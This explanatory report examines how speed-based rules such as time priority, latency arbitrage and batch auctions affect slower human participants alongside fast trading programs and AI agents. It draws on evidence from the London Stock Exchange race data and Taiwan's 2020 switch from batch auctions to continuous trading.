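# Keeping slower human participants viable in institutions shared with fast AI agents

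## Why speed decides who can take part

Many institutions deal with people in the order they arrive. A stock exchange fills the oldest order at a given price first, a box office sells to whoever is at the front of the queue, and many online forums put the earliest comments at the top of the page. First come, first served is easy to run, and people tend to accept it as fair when everyone moves at roughly the same pace. But a program can respond in a small fraction of the time a person needs, and it can keep responding day and night.

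In the 1990s, people on trading floors and at dealing desks still handled most financial transactions. Algorithmic trading now makes up 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets, according to the European Central Bank. Other institutions face a similar change because of AI agents, which are programs, usually running on a language model, that act for a person or firm without approval of each step. They can buy tickets, bid in auctions, negotiate prices and write submissions to public bodies. How slower human participants fare alongside them depends a good deal on how the institution decides whose request comes first and how many requests it accepts from one source.

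### Order books and time priority

Most stock exchanges use a continuous limit order book, a constantly updated list of offers to buy and sell. A trader who can wait sends a limit order, which sets the worst price the trader will accept and stays on the list until someone takes it. A trader in a hurry sends a market order, which trades at once against the best offer on the list. The bid is the highest price offered by a buyer on the list, the ask is the lowest price offered by a seller, and the spread is the gap between them.

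*Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) gives an example using Microsoft shares. The bid is $24.062 and the ask is $24.069, so the spread is $0.007, which is what anyone would lose by buying a share and immediately selling it. A buyer then orders 2,000 shares at up to $24.08. The exchange fills 1,700 of these from waiting sellers, cheapest first and each at the seller's own price. After that, no one is left who will sell at $24.08 or less, so the other 300 wait as a limit order to buy at $24.08. The bid is now $24.08 and the ask is $24.09.

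Waiting carries its own risks. *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) explains that a limit order may trade on better terms than a market order. But it may also never trade, and the news can change while it waits.

Several traders are often waiting at the same price, and most exchanges then handle their requests one at a time in order of arrival, a rule called time priority. Arrival order also decides what happens when public news makes a waiting offer out of date. Its owner sends a message to withdraw it while other traders send messages to take it, and Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) point out in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that only the first message to reach the exchange matters. Economists call the profit from winning such a race latency arbitrage, where latency is the time between an event and a participant's response reaching the institution. The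 paper describes a cable between New York and Chicago that cost an estimated $300 million and cut the round trip for messages from 16 milliseconds to 13 (a blink of the eye takes about 400).

Exchanges inherited time priority from human trading, but Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, observe that computers apply it much more literally. Two brokers who called out within the same half-second had effectively tied. Even if many firms with identical equipment see the same news at the same instant, an electronic exchange processes one firm's message before the others, and that firm collects the profit. Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026), in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, warn that AI agents may learn to do whatever a market's rules make profitable, including racing, so training them to behave well may not be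 enough.

A ticket sale is like an order book with a single fixed price. Buyers can't get ahead by offering more, so the order in which they arrive decides who gets a ticket. Appointments at a public office work the same way, and are often free. In a comment thread that runs from oldest to newest, people compete for readers' attention. Early comments collect replies and votes while the page is still short, and a late one sits beneath hundreds of others. Latecomers can still post, but fewer readers see their comments.

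### Reacting sooner and acting more often

A program can beat a person to a ticket by reacting sooner when the sale opens. It can also win by acting more often, for instance by checking the booking page for cancellations every few seconds through the night. These two advantages call for different rules, though discussions of speed often conflate them.

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent's operating speed as part of its quality, and treats the number of agents a person can run as a separate source of advantage, closer to directing a workforce than to owning a better tool. The returns from adding agents may fall sharply when the agents are very alike, because their work overlaps. But in a public consultation that stays open for two months, someone who can send ten thousand differently worded comments may gain a great deal, even though commenting in the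 first minute brings little advantage.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) emphasises frequency most. It forecasts that agents will interact orders of magnitude more often than people can, including through "high-frequency negotiation", in which personal assistants haggle constantly on their users' behalf. Frequency also has a simpler effect on reputation. According to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), a person typically works one or a few jobs a year, whereas an agent could finish many in a month, so clients would learn much sooner how good the agent is. The resulting track record helps the agent win its next job, even if no single job goes to the fastest applicant.

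### How large the gaps are

Trading programs compete over microseconds, or millionths of a second. Aquilina and his co-authors measured the programs' winning margins using London Stock Exchange message records from autumn 2015. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) tested how fast people can respond by having 1,469 adults press a button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen, which required no reading or decision. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012) bases its limit for an attentive human trader on a harder task, using the time a chess grandmaster takes to realise that her king is in checkmate.

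Language-model agents work on a different time scale. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) timed agents that operate an ordinary desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a collection of long office tasks, provides human times for similar work and a comparison with an older collection of short tasks.

| Participant | What the time measures | Time | Source |
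|---|---|---|---|
| Trading programs | Most common gap between the winner of a race and the first loser | 5–10 microseconds | Aquilina and colleagues |
| People | Pressing a button at a signal, mean | 0.23 seconds | Woods and colleagues |
| Chess grandmaster | Noticing checkmate | 0.65 seconds | *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Short desktop task, mean | about 90 seconds | Aggarwal and colleagues |
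| People | Short desktop task, median | about 2 minutes | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Long desktop task, mean | 15–21 minutes | Aggarwal and colleagues |
| People | Long desktop task, median | about 1.6 hours | *OSWorld 2.0* |

The London figure is a margin between rivals, not a full reaction time, but a person takes more than 20,000 times as long to press a button. Humans are much closer in speed to language-model agents. They are slightly slower on short tasks and take perhaps five or six times as long on long ones. This comparison is rough because the agent's times are averages over selected tasks, the human times are medians over whole collections, and the agent earned only 75–77% of the available marks on the long tasks.

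A person might beat an agent that works by viewing and clicking on a screen in a contest of pure reflexes. The usual set-up takes two to three seconds between an agent's click and its next view of the screen, roughly ten times a human reaction. Aggarwal and his co-authors built a connection that cuts this to between 2 and 28 milliseconds, but the model still needs time to work out its next move. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, lists latency among the main bottlenecks for trading agents built on language models. A simple script written for one booking page is faster than either the person or the agent. Since agents can write and run code, an agent may well do the planning itself and use a script for the steps where speed matters.

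Much human delay occurs because people are asleep or busy with other work, and has little to do with reflexes. Developers interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) said that an agent that takes five minutes is still more than ten times faster than handing the task to a colleague, especially when the team is short-staffed. Some run their agents' requests in hourly or overnight batches, because people can take days to do the same work.

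A rule that closes one of these gaps can leave the others open. Suppose an exchange collects orders for one second and then clears them together at one price, in what is called a batch auction. A head start of ten microseconds is then worth almost nothing, but a person who needs ten seconds to read the news is still ten auctions late. Budish and his co-authors, who proposed intervals of about a second, meant to end the race among machines, and remarked that "ordinary investors might not even notice the difference." If the interval were a whole day, the person would have time to read and think, but a program could still send a thousand orders for every one of the person's. A limit on orders per person would prevent that, provided the exchange can tell one person with a thousand accounts from a thousand people.

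### Entry, terms and influence

Slower participants remain viable in an institution if they can enter it, get terms comparable to those of fast participants, and affect the outcome. An institution may meet some of these conditions but not others.

Entry here means actually being able to get in, not just being allowed to. A ticket site that anyone may visit doesn't give people entry in this sense if it sells out before a person can type in a card number. Sharp and his co-authors make a similar distinction for AI agents, between an agent being available and a given person being able to afford and operate it.

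Terms are the price a person pays, the wait, and the chance of success, each compared with what a fast participant gets. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different standard for markets that people share with AI agents. Under it, designers may pursue any declared goal for the market as a whole, so long as no person ends up below a reference level, such as that person's result in the existing market. This protects people from loss, but it would allow a market in which the owners of fast agents take nearly all the gains and everyone else gains a little. Comparing people with fast participants would reveal that gap, but both could still get bad terms, so it helps to compare people's results with the reference level as well.

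A good score for a whole market doesn't show that its slower members do well. Chen and his co-authors simulated a prediction market, where traders bet on future events. With simple programs as traders, batch clearing brought prices closer to what the evidence supported and raised the slow traders' average result from −3.4 to +9.2. When Anthropic's Claude models read the news for the traders, batch clearing still improved the market's overall score but no longer protected the slow traders. Neither version included real people.

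Influence is the hardest of the three to measure. A public consultation may accept every comment on the same terms and still give residents no say if officials receive far more text than they can read. A useful measure compares what a person's contribution can achieve now with what it could achieve before fast participants arrived. Equal influence would be too high a standard, because a small investor could not move the price of a large company's shares even then.

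### Whether people need to stay

Stock trading gives some reason to doubt it. Aquilina and his co-authors credit the move from human to electronic markets with clearly lowering the cost of trading. The people who lost their place were mostly intermediaries, and the investors they had served paid less. But most of the fall in costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were racing over microseconds, so it is stronger evidence that automation helped investors than that the race did.

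Elsewhere, people might do better by delegating to an agent than by acting themselves. Hadfield and Koh note in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that an agent can compare prices and research products at little cost. They cite a fact-checking experiment in which letting the AI decide alone whenever it was confident enough worked almost as well as the best possible arrangement, and they ask how much efficiency a society gives up by insisting on a human in the loop. Sharp and his co-authors think agents that fill in forms and claim entitlements could help people who now struggle to get through the paperwork. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) adds that agents could weaken online platforms' hold over their users.

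An agent has to know what its owner wants, but nobody can write down a preference for every possible choice. Hadfield and Koh argue that, as a result, the owner gets the wrong goods, and if many agents err in the same direction, as copies of one model might, prices stop reflecting what people want. The errors cancel out only in large markets, and only if they are independent and average to zero. Tomašev and his co-authors report from early studies that the more capable assistant tends to negotiate the better deal, so delegation can also replace a gap in speed with a gap in the quality of agents. People with few alternatives are likely to rely on their agents most, and they suffer most when the service fails.

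Slower participants can also leave. On Euronext Amsterdam, the Dutch stock exchange, the continuous order book's share of trading in large companies fell from 65% to under 45% between 2020 and 2025, excluding trades that firms made on their own account. The trading moved to the closing auction, a single clearing at the end of the day. Chen and his co-authors interpret this as investors rejecting a market that rewards speed. That is plausible, though funds that track an index have other reasons to want the closing price. Leaving works only if there is a slower venue to move to, and there is none for a public consultation and usually none for a sold-out concert.

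Speed also affects who can step in when machines go wrong. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025) notes that some price crashes end within seconds, leaving staff little chance to intervene. Having human traders present would not be enough to solve this, because someone would need the time and authority to halt trading.

Chen and his co-authors argue that even highly capable agents would not make human participation unnecessary, because people remain affected parties, with purposes, rights and information they may choose to withhold, and because deciding whose interests count takes more than capability. The argument is stronger for some institutions than for others. Someone who wants to buy a share at a fair price loses little by sending a competent agent. But when a town asks its residents about a new road, it wants to know what they think, and an agent that answers without consulting its owner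 can only guess.

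## The London Stock Exchange: measuring races for out-of-date prices

Stock exchanges timestamp every request they receive, so their records are unusually good evidence of what speed is worth and who pays for it. Most of this evidence concerns high-frequency trading, in which firms use very fast computers to send and withdraw large numbers of orders. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) summarizes the dispute over this practice. Defenders say these firms make markets more efficient and easier to trade in, while critics worry that they destabilize markets and disadvantage investors who can't afford the equipment. Part of the disagreement arises because fast firms both offer prices at which other people can trade and trade against other people's offers when those go out of date.

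### How equally fast firms end up in a race

In a model by Budish, Cramton and Shim, N equally fast firms trade one share. One firm offers to buy just below the share's current value and to sell just above it, with a spread of s between the two prices. An investor who wants to trade immediately pays s/2 more than the share is worth when buying, or gets s/2 less when selling, and that firm keeps the difference.

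Now public news changes the share's value by an amount J. One of the firm's quotes becomes stale, meaning its price no longer reflects public information. If J is larger than s/2, whoever trades against the stale quote gains J − s/2 at the quoting firm's expense. All N firms see the news at the same instant. The quoting firm sends a message to cancel the quote, and the other N − 1 firms each send an order to trade against it, which traders call sniping. Each message is equally likely to come first, so the quoting firm cancels in time with probability 1/N and loses the race with probability (N − 1)/N. With five firms, it loses four races out of five on average, even though no rival is faster or better informed.

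The quoting firm recovers these losses from investors through the spread. It could also give up quoting and become a sniper, and firms will switch between the two jobs until both pay the same. If investors arrive at rate λ_invest and jumps in value at rate λ_jump, the expected profits are:

Quoting: λ_invest · s/2 − (N − 1)/N · λ_jump · Pr(J > s/2) · E[J − s/2 | J > s/2]

Sniping: 1/N · λ_jump · Pr(J > s/2) · E[J − s/2 | J > s/2]

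Here Pr(J > s/2) is the probability that a jump is large enough to be worth racing for, and the last term is the average gain when it is. Setting the two profits equal makes N drop out:

λ_invest · s/2 = λ_jump · Pr(J > s/2) · E[J − s/2 | J > s/2]

Suppose ten investors arrive each minute to trade one share each, and the share's value jumps by 4 cents twice a minute. The condition becomes 10 × s/2 = 2 × (4 − s/2), which gives a spread of about 1.33 cents. Investors pay half the spread on each trade, a total of 6.67 cents a minute. Each race is worth 3.33 cents, so the two races each minute are worth the same 6.67 cents. With five firms, the quoting firm collects 6.67 cents a minute, loses 5.33 in races and keeps 1.33. Each sniper wins a fifth of the races and also makes 1.33 cents a minute.

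Adding firms divides this money into smaller shares without reducing the spread. Making every firm faster doesn't reduce it either, because one message still has to arrive first. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma in which each firm has to buy speed to protect itself, all of them bear the cost, and investors pay for it through the spread.

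In an extension of the model, Aquilina and colleagues show that a slow firm can also quote prices, but it loses every race. At a spread of 1.33 cents, it earns 6.67 cents a minute from investors and loses all of it to the snipers. Slow firms can therefore stay in the market and match the fast firms' prices, but they make no profit, while every fast firm makes a profit before equipment costs.

The example leaves out traders with private information. A quoting firm also loses money to these traders, a problem economists call adverse selection, and it has to charge for that under any trading rule. The whole spread in the example comes from handling messages one at a time, so it would disappear under the batch auctions that Budish and his co-authors propose.

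### Finding the losers

Earlier researchers could value particular races but couldn't count the races in a whole market, because the usual exchange data show only the winners. Budish and his co-authors, for example, estimated that one race, between futures on the S&P 500 share index and funds that track the index, was worth about $75 million a year.

An order to take a stale quote usually carries an instruction to trade immediately or expire. If another firm has already taken the quote, the order expires and the list of offers doesn't change. A request to cancel an offer that has just traded also leaves the list unchanged. Neither message appears in the ordinary data, but the exchange replies to tell the sender that it was too late. Aquilina and colleagues realised that they could use these replies to see who had lost a race.

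The Financial Conduct Authority, a British financial regulator, used its legal powers to obtain the full message traffic from the London Stock Exchange. The messages covered the companies in the FTSE 350 index from 17 August to 16 October 2015. After dropping one day with corrupted data, the researchers had 43 trading days and about 2.2 billion messages. A single clock had timestamped every message at the outer edge of the exchange's network, the point after which a sender's speed no longer matters.

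The researchers counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market. At least one had to try to take an offer, at least one had to succeed, and at least one had to fail. Their messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and report the result, and the fastest firms needed another 29 microseconds to respond. The window therefore averaged about 200 microseconds, and the researchers capped it at 500.

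The average share in the FTSE 100, the hundred largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Shares in the 250 smaller companies averaged 70, and some had almost none. If messages had arrived at random, two relevant ones would have arrived within 200 microseconds of each other only once or twice a day in a typical FTSE 100 share, so coincidence explains very few of the races.

In the median race, the first successful message beat the first failed one by 46 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the loser's message reached the exchange first, but the winner's passed through the exchange's computers slightly sooner. Races in the average FTSE 100 share totalled 0.043 seconds a day. About 22% of trading in FTSE 100 shares, by value, happened during these races.

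### Six firms and everyone else

Six firms won 82% of the races in FTSE 100 shares. The first loser was also one of these six in about 85% of races, much as the model predicts when a few firms are almost equally fast. Four of the six mainly took other firms' offers, while the other two also posted many themselves.

| | Four firms that mostly take | Two firms that take and quote | All other firms |
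|---|---|---|---|
| Races won | 54% | 28% | 18% |
| Share of race trading as taker | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| Share of race trading as owner of the offer | 11% | 31% | 58% |
| Tried to cancel when their own offer was at stake | 45% | 31% | 8% |
| Result of quoting, in races (basis points) | −1.49 | −1.78 | −1.93 |
| Result of quoting, outside races | +0.46 | +0.31 | +0.15 |
| Result of quoting, overall | +0.02 | −0.12 | −0.30 |

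The last three rows show the gain or loss to the owner of an offer ten seconds after a trade, counting its half of the spread and the later change in price. A basis point is a hundredth of a percent, so −1.93 is a loss of £1.93 on £10,000 of shares.

Even the fastest firms lose money when someone snipes their offers. The slower firms lose a little more in races and make a little less outside them, so overall they end up about 0.2 basis points behind the top six, or 20p on a £10,000 trade. The larger difference is that the fast firms can make money back by sniping. In the most common type of race trade, one of the four firms that mostly take offers took one from a firm outside the top six. These trades made up 34% of race trading by value.

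Firms outside the six rarely tried to cancel their stale quotes. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that by the time a slower firm realizes its quote is stale, it has already heard that the quote has traded. They also point out that the average loss is small enough to treat as a cost of doing business.

Some races start without any outside news. In about 14% of races, the best price had changed within the previous 100 microseconds, usually because someone had just posted a more attractive offer. An investment fund's trading program might do this to complete a purchase sooner, and if the offer reflects no new information, fast firms will compete to accept it. In these races, firms outside the top six had posted 71% of what the racers took. A fund that wanted a quick trade may be happy with the result, so not every slow participant whose offer is taken in a race is harmed by an out-of-date price.

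### From £2 a race to $5 billion a year

The average race in a FTSE 100 share was worth about £2 to its winner, judging by the market price ten seconds later. About one race in five showed a loss after one second, because the signal that set it off can be misleading. But about 71,000 races took place each day across the index, and together they were worth about £132,000.

Aquilina and colleagues divide these profits by the value of all trading and call the result the latency arbitrage tax. It is 0.42 basis points, or 0.53 if they divide only by the value of trades outside races, which bear the cost in the model. At the higher rate, an investor who buys £10,000 of shares pays about 50p because of the races.

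To estimate how much investors would save without races, the researchers used a version of the break-even condition that includes private information. Quoting firms would still have to charge for losses to better-informed traders, but no longer for losses to snipers. The proportional saving is therefore the race profits divided by the spread paid outside races. Investors paid an average spread of just over 3 basis points per trade, measured from the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices, and the race profits of 0.53 basis points are about 17% of that. The estimated saving is about 20% for the largest companies and about 12% for the next 250, because the smaller companies' spreads are several times wider.

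The 17% figure is calculated from the model and assumes that competition would make quoting firms pass on the whole saving. It also depends on how close together messages must be to count as a race. With a window of 50 microseconds the saving falls to 7%, and with 3 milliseconds it rises to 42%. The longer window includes firms with good but not leading equipment, but it is also more likely to include messages that had nothing to do with the race. It still misses firms that could see they were too late and never sent a message.

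A second calculation attributes about a third of investors' trading costs to races. It counts the full price movement after a race as a loss to the owner of the offer, while the 17% estimate first subtracts the half-spread the winner paid. The 17% figure is the better guide to what investors might save.

The researchers applied the 0.42 basis point tax to trading on the world's stock exchanges in 2018 and got about $4.8 billion a year, which they round to $5 billion, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. Britain's share is only about £60 million, so nearly all of the global figure comes from markets where they had no message data, and they didn't adjust for differences in how those markets work. American shares, for example, trade on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues, and a price change on one can start races on all the others. The total also leaves out futures, currencies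 and government bonds.

These measurements are eleven years old, and newer ones are less direct. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examines trades only microseconds apart on CME, the Chicago futures exchange, and treats races as the leading explanation. But CME's public data omit failed attempts, so firms might instead be reacting to the previous trade, or the exchange's systems might be bunching orders.

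Competition on cryptocurrency exchanges has become faster. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) measured the delay between the two steps of one kind of arbitrage on Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange. At first, most of this trading took 70–80 milliseconds between steps, but almost all of it now takes less than 10, barely enough time for a message to travel to the exchange and back. Even the earlier delay was about a third of the time a person needs to press a button, so people were too slow from the start, and the faster competition displaced slower programs instead.

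### Whether fast firms make trading cheaper

The cost of the races has to be weighed against the benefits computers have brought to the rest of the market. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* cites research by Hendershott and colleagues finding that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative. A program that updates its prices quickly is less likely to trade at an out-of-date one, and it can serve more customers without extra staff.

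In *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading*, Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues (2026) try to separate the benefits of fast trading from its harms. Public data don't show which trades involve high-frequency firms, but the American exchange Nasdaq had labelled those trades for 120 shares in 2008 and 2009. The researchers used the 2009 labels to train a model to recognise high-frequency trading from 24 public measures, such as the number of trades and the quantity on offer. They then applied the model to 8,314 American shares from 2010 to 2023, estimating separately how much high-frequency firms quoted and how much they traded by accepting other traders' quotes.

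High-frequency quoting was associated with lower trading costs, and taking with higher ones. Spreads were 28% lower with a one-standard-deviation increase in quoting and 38% higher with the same increase in taking. Taking includes more than latency arbitrage, but the two are connected, since high-frequency firms in the original 120 shares took slightly more and quoted slightly less on days with more stale prices to exploit.

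High-frequency firms choose which shares to trade partly because of how those shares already behave, so these figures don't show cause and effect. To address this, Ibikunle and colleagues used differences in earlier share prices, assuming that these affected spreads only through high-frequency trading. Nobody can test that assumption directly, and they put more weight on the direction and relative size of the results than on the exact percentages. The use of 2009 labels is a smaller worry, because a similar model trained on 2009 data from Euronext Paris identified high-frequency trading as well in 2017 as in 2010.

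During the COVID-19 crisis, the link between high-frequency quoting and lower spreads grew 28% stronger, even as spreads in general widened sharply. For long crises, this counts against another criticism of fast firms, that they will withdraw when they are most needed. We can infer little from it about crashes that last seconds.

Which firms large investors such as pension funds trade with may matter more to them than how fast those firms are. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Putniņš and Barbara, 2020) used a regulator's records that identify individual traders. One group of algorithmic traders doubled institutions' trading costs, and another group offset much of the increase. The study found no evidence that speed set the harmful group apart. A rule that slowed everyone down could therefore hinder helpful firms and leave some harmful strategies untouched.

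### What slower investors lose

The London evidence is mainly about the terms that slower participants get. Someone who buys shares at the best available price pays for the races through a slightly wider spread. Aquilina and colleagues conclude that "ordinary households need not worry" about this in their saving decisions, which seems right, since the cost is 50p on £10,000. The cost matters more to large funds, which would pay about £53,000 on £1 billion of trading, and some of the money in those funds belongs to the same households.

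A person who posts an offer and waits is in a weaker position because no one can cancel by hand in less than a millisecond. But the London data identify the firms that sent messages, not their customers. "All other firms" may include trading companies only slightly behind the leaders as well as brokers acting for individuals, so the group's results can't show what happens to a person's own waiting order.

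Some orders from individuals never reach this kind of market. On LS Exchange, a European venue for retail investors, a single market maker trades with all of them. An abstract reproduced in the newsletter *Quant Papers (Market MicroStructure, Algo Trading and HFT)* describes a study of savings plans there, which buy for their owners on a fixed schedule. The researchers compared the prices with those on Xetra, the main German exchange, and found that execution quality was high overall. A scheduled purchase isn't a response to news, so the market maker has no reason to fear that the buyer knows more than it does. Savings plans are probably the easiest orders to fill at good prices, and people who trade in response to news may get worse ones.

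Large funds sometimes trade in dark pools, private venues that hide orders and often copy their prices from a public exchange. When the copied price lags behind, a fast trader can see the current price and trade at the old one. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) cites a study in which high-frequency traders were on the profitable side of 96–99% of such trades. The sums may still be modest, since an earlier estimate put the potential profits in British dark pools at about £4.2 million a year.

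Using a fast broker doesn't fully close the gap. Sagade, Scharnowski and Westheide studied brokers that keep their computers next to the exchange's and found that customers' orders still cost substantially more to execute than the brokers' own. The evidence suggests that customers' orders are monitored less actively. The brokers may have less reason to watch them closely, or customers may choose unsuitable trading programs. *When AI Trading Agents Compete* (2025) simulates a related problem, in which a fund splits a large purchase into many small orders and a faster market maker, trained by trial and error, trades to the fund's disadvantage.

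The evidence on barriers to entry is about trading firms rather than individual investors. An American trading executive told one of the researchers that only seven firms in the United States were on the "lead lap", which suggests that few firms can compete in the races. This doesn't keep ordinary investors out of the market, because they can buy shares through a broker without racing.

The London study did not measure influence, which in a stock market means the ability to move prices by trading on what one knows, but Ibikunle and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. They looked at how much of the news in a company's earnings report was already in the share price before publication. An increase of one standard deviation in high-frequency taking was associated with 18% less of this early information, and the same increase in quoting with 9% more. If the relationship is causal, fast takers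 may discourage investors who spend weeks studying a company by making it more expensive to act on what they find. Most of those investors are professionals with their own trading programs, so this too is evidence more about slower firms than about individuals trading by hand.

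## The Taiwan Stock Exchange: from batch auctions to continuous trading

The estimate that races account for about 17% of the spread in London comes from a model, because the London Stock Exchange handled orders one at a time throughout the study. Taiwan allows a more direct comparison, because its stock exchange switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020 after 35 years of holding batch auctions throughout the trading day. The exchange told the Taipei Times that by then no other major market ran auctions this way. Critics of racing recommend the opposite switch, but this one let researchers compare the two designs using the same companies' shares. The exchange had shortened the gap between auctions several times before 2020, and its records from those years show how individuals and institutions each responded.

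### How a batch auction sets a price

A batch auction sets a single price, the one at which the most shares can trade. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) gives an example in New Taiwan dollars (NTD). During the interval, buyers bid for 20 shares at NTD 10.00, 50 at NTD 9.99 and more at lower prices. Sellers offer 50 shares at NTD 10.00, another 50 at NTD 10.01 and more at higher prices. Buyers and sellers overlap only at NTD 10.00, so 20 shares trade at that price. The exchange then publishes the remaining orders, including 30 shares for sale at NTD 10.00 and bids for 50 at NTD 9.99, and carries them over into the next auction. If nobody had bid more than NTD 9.99, no shares would have traded.

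Everyone who trades in an auction gets the same price. If another buyer had bid NTD 10.02 for 10 shares, 30 shares would have traded, and that buyer would have paid NTD 10.00.

Sellers in the example offered 50 shares at NTD 10.00 but sold only 20, so the exchange also needs a rule for choosing which orders to fill. Taiwan's exchange filled the best-priced orders first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest (Tseng, 2024, *Order Choices, Order Execution Quality and Trading Volume*). An early order therefore still had some advantage, whereas arrival order within the interval doesn't count in the design that Budish and his co-authors propose.

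### What a head start is worth

Suppose one trader responds to news δ seconds sooner than another, and auctions take place every τ seconds. Their orders usually enter the same auction, so the head start matters only when the faster order meets the deadline and the slower one misses it. If the faster trader reacts almost instantly, this happens when news breaks in the last δ seconds before an auction. If news is equally likely to break at any moment, the head start therefore matters for a fraction δ/τ of news.

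A firm that is 100 microseconds ahead of its rivals wins every race in a continuous market. With an auction every 100 milliseconds, its lead matters for only 0.1% of news. Even with an auction every five seconds, a person who is two seconds behind a program misses the program's auction 40% of the time. Cutting that to 1% would take an interval of 200 seconds. If the delay δ is longer than the auction interval τ, the slower trader always misses at least one auction, and the average number missed is δ/τ.

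Auctions can also help a slow trader who misses the deadline. For example, a person might still be offering 50 shares at NTD 10.00 each after news has made them worth NTD 10.05. In a continuous market, the first firm to respond gets them at that price. In an auction that ignores arrival order, several firms can bid in time, and any of them can outbid the others by a cent. Their bids push the price towards NTD 10.05, and the seller receives most of the difference. According to Markets Media, Budish describes this as changing competition on speed into competition on price. The seller benefits in this way only if at least two fast firms want the same shares.

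The formula counts missed auctions, not money lost. News also doesn't always break at random moments, since companies and governments publish a good deal of it at fixed times.

### From two minutes to five seconds

Taiwan began batching in 1985, when computer-assisted matching replaced a manual system that had handled trades one by one. Auctions were at first held every two minutes. The exchange shortened the interval after fully automating matching in 1993, reaching 25 seconds by 2005. *Call Auction Frequency and Market Quality* (Twu and Wang, 2017) lists the dates of the later cuts. The last column below applies δ/τ to a person two seconds behind a program.

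| In force from | Time between auctions | News for which the person misses the program's auction |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 25 seconds | 8% |
| 10 May 2010 | 20 seconds | 10% |
| 1 July 2013 | 15 seconds | 13% |
| 24 February 2014 | 10 seconds | 20% |
| 29 December 2014 | 5 seconds | 40% |
| 23 March 2020 | Continuous trading | 100% |

With an auction every five seconds, the exchange could hold up to 3,180 auctions a day in each company's shares, five times as many as at 25 seconds, but many produced no trade. Twu and Wang found that the proportion of auctions with a trade fell from about 80% at 25 seconds to 37% at five seconds for large companies.

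Auctions in smaller companies' shares often ran late. Tseng explains that if an auction would have changed nothing, the exchange delayed it until an order arrived that affected the published prices or quantities. The average gap between auctions for small companies stayed above 15 seconds even when the official interval was five. These longer gaps didn't necessarily give people more time, because in a quiet share the first trader to react to news could set off the auction and trade before anyone else had responded, much as in a continuous market.

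Twu and Wang also tried to find the best interval for the market as a whole. Prices reflected information best at 25 seconds and were most stable at 10, while trades moved prices least at five. Giving the three qualities equal weight, they ranked five seconds highest among the intervals Taiwan had tried, and estimated from theoretical models that about two seconds would be better still. At that interval, the order of a person who was two seconds slower than a program would always go into a later auction. Their measures don't distinguish between kinds of trader, so an interval can score well even if it is too short for people.

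### Individuals and institutions in faster auctions

The exchange's records label each order as coming from an individual or an institution. Tseng used these labels to study the cut from 20 to 15 seconds in 2013 and the cut from 10 to 5 seconds in 2014. The data covered nearly 128 million orders for 120 large and 120 small companies, from the 15 trading days before and after each change.

Institutions sent most of their new orders in the first second after the previous auction's results appeared. They also cancelled many old orders, and cancellations made up about half of their messages in that second. Individuals spread their orders fairly evenly across the interval between auctions, sending slightly fewer in the last second or two. Tseng attributes the institutions' rush to the rule that filled the earliest orders first at each price. Batching had therefore slowed the competition for a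 place in the queue but had not ended it.

Tseng reports that individuals placed fewer new orders after the cut to five seconds. For shares in large companies, they also priced their orders more cautiously, bidding less and asking more. Their orders became less likely to trade in the next auction, although their chance of trading by the end of the day didn't clearly change. Institutions priced their orders more aggressively, and their share of trading in the 32 most heavily traded companies rose by about 1.56%.

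This is roughly what we would expect if faster auctions favoured professionals, but the evidence is fragile. Both results appear only after statistical adjustments for market conditions. The simple averages show no clear change in the number of orders from individuals, and almost none in the institutions' share of trading in those 32 companies. Every listed company changed over on the same day, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. As a partial substitute, Tseng estimated each day's market trend from the opening auction, which still lasted 30 minutes. The exchange also published prices more often because the intervals were shorter, and the study couldn't separate the two effects.

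One contrary result was that individuals' waiting orders faced less overall risk after the cut to five seconds, counting both the risk of trading at an out-of-date price and the risk of missing a good trade. Tseng suspects that people were pricing more cautiously, and doubts that they had become better at watching the market. If so, they avoided some losses by giving up some quick trades. The data don't include account numbers, so nobody can tell whether individuals as a group ended up with more or less money.

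Individuals were still trading. In a typical small company, institutions accounted for 13% of trading by value, compared with 45% in a typical large one. Professionals may have had little interest in small companies, where there is less to trade, so these figures are better evidence of where individuals still traded than of whether the auctions had kept them there.

### The switch in March 2020

The exchange first proposed continuous trading as one of several measures to boost falling turnover, according to a Taipei Times (2016) report. By 2020, it also argued that the change would give investors more information before they traded. Taiwan's options and warrants already traded continuously, so the change would make it easier to combine them with shares. On the day of the switch, the exchange also introduced new order types, including the immediate-or-cancel orders that racing firms commonly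 use elsewhere. Any effect of the switch therefore includes the effect of these orders.

Indriawan and colleagues studied the 100 largest companies on the exchange. The pandemic was disrupting markets everywhere in March 2020, so they compared November 2019 to January 2020 with May to July 2020. They also paired each company with a Korean one of similar size, trading volume and volatility. Korea's exchange traded continuously throughout, and the two countries had responded to the pandemic in similar ways. The researchers attributed any greater rise in costs in Taiwan than in Korea to the switch.

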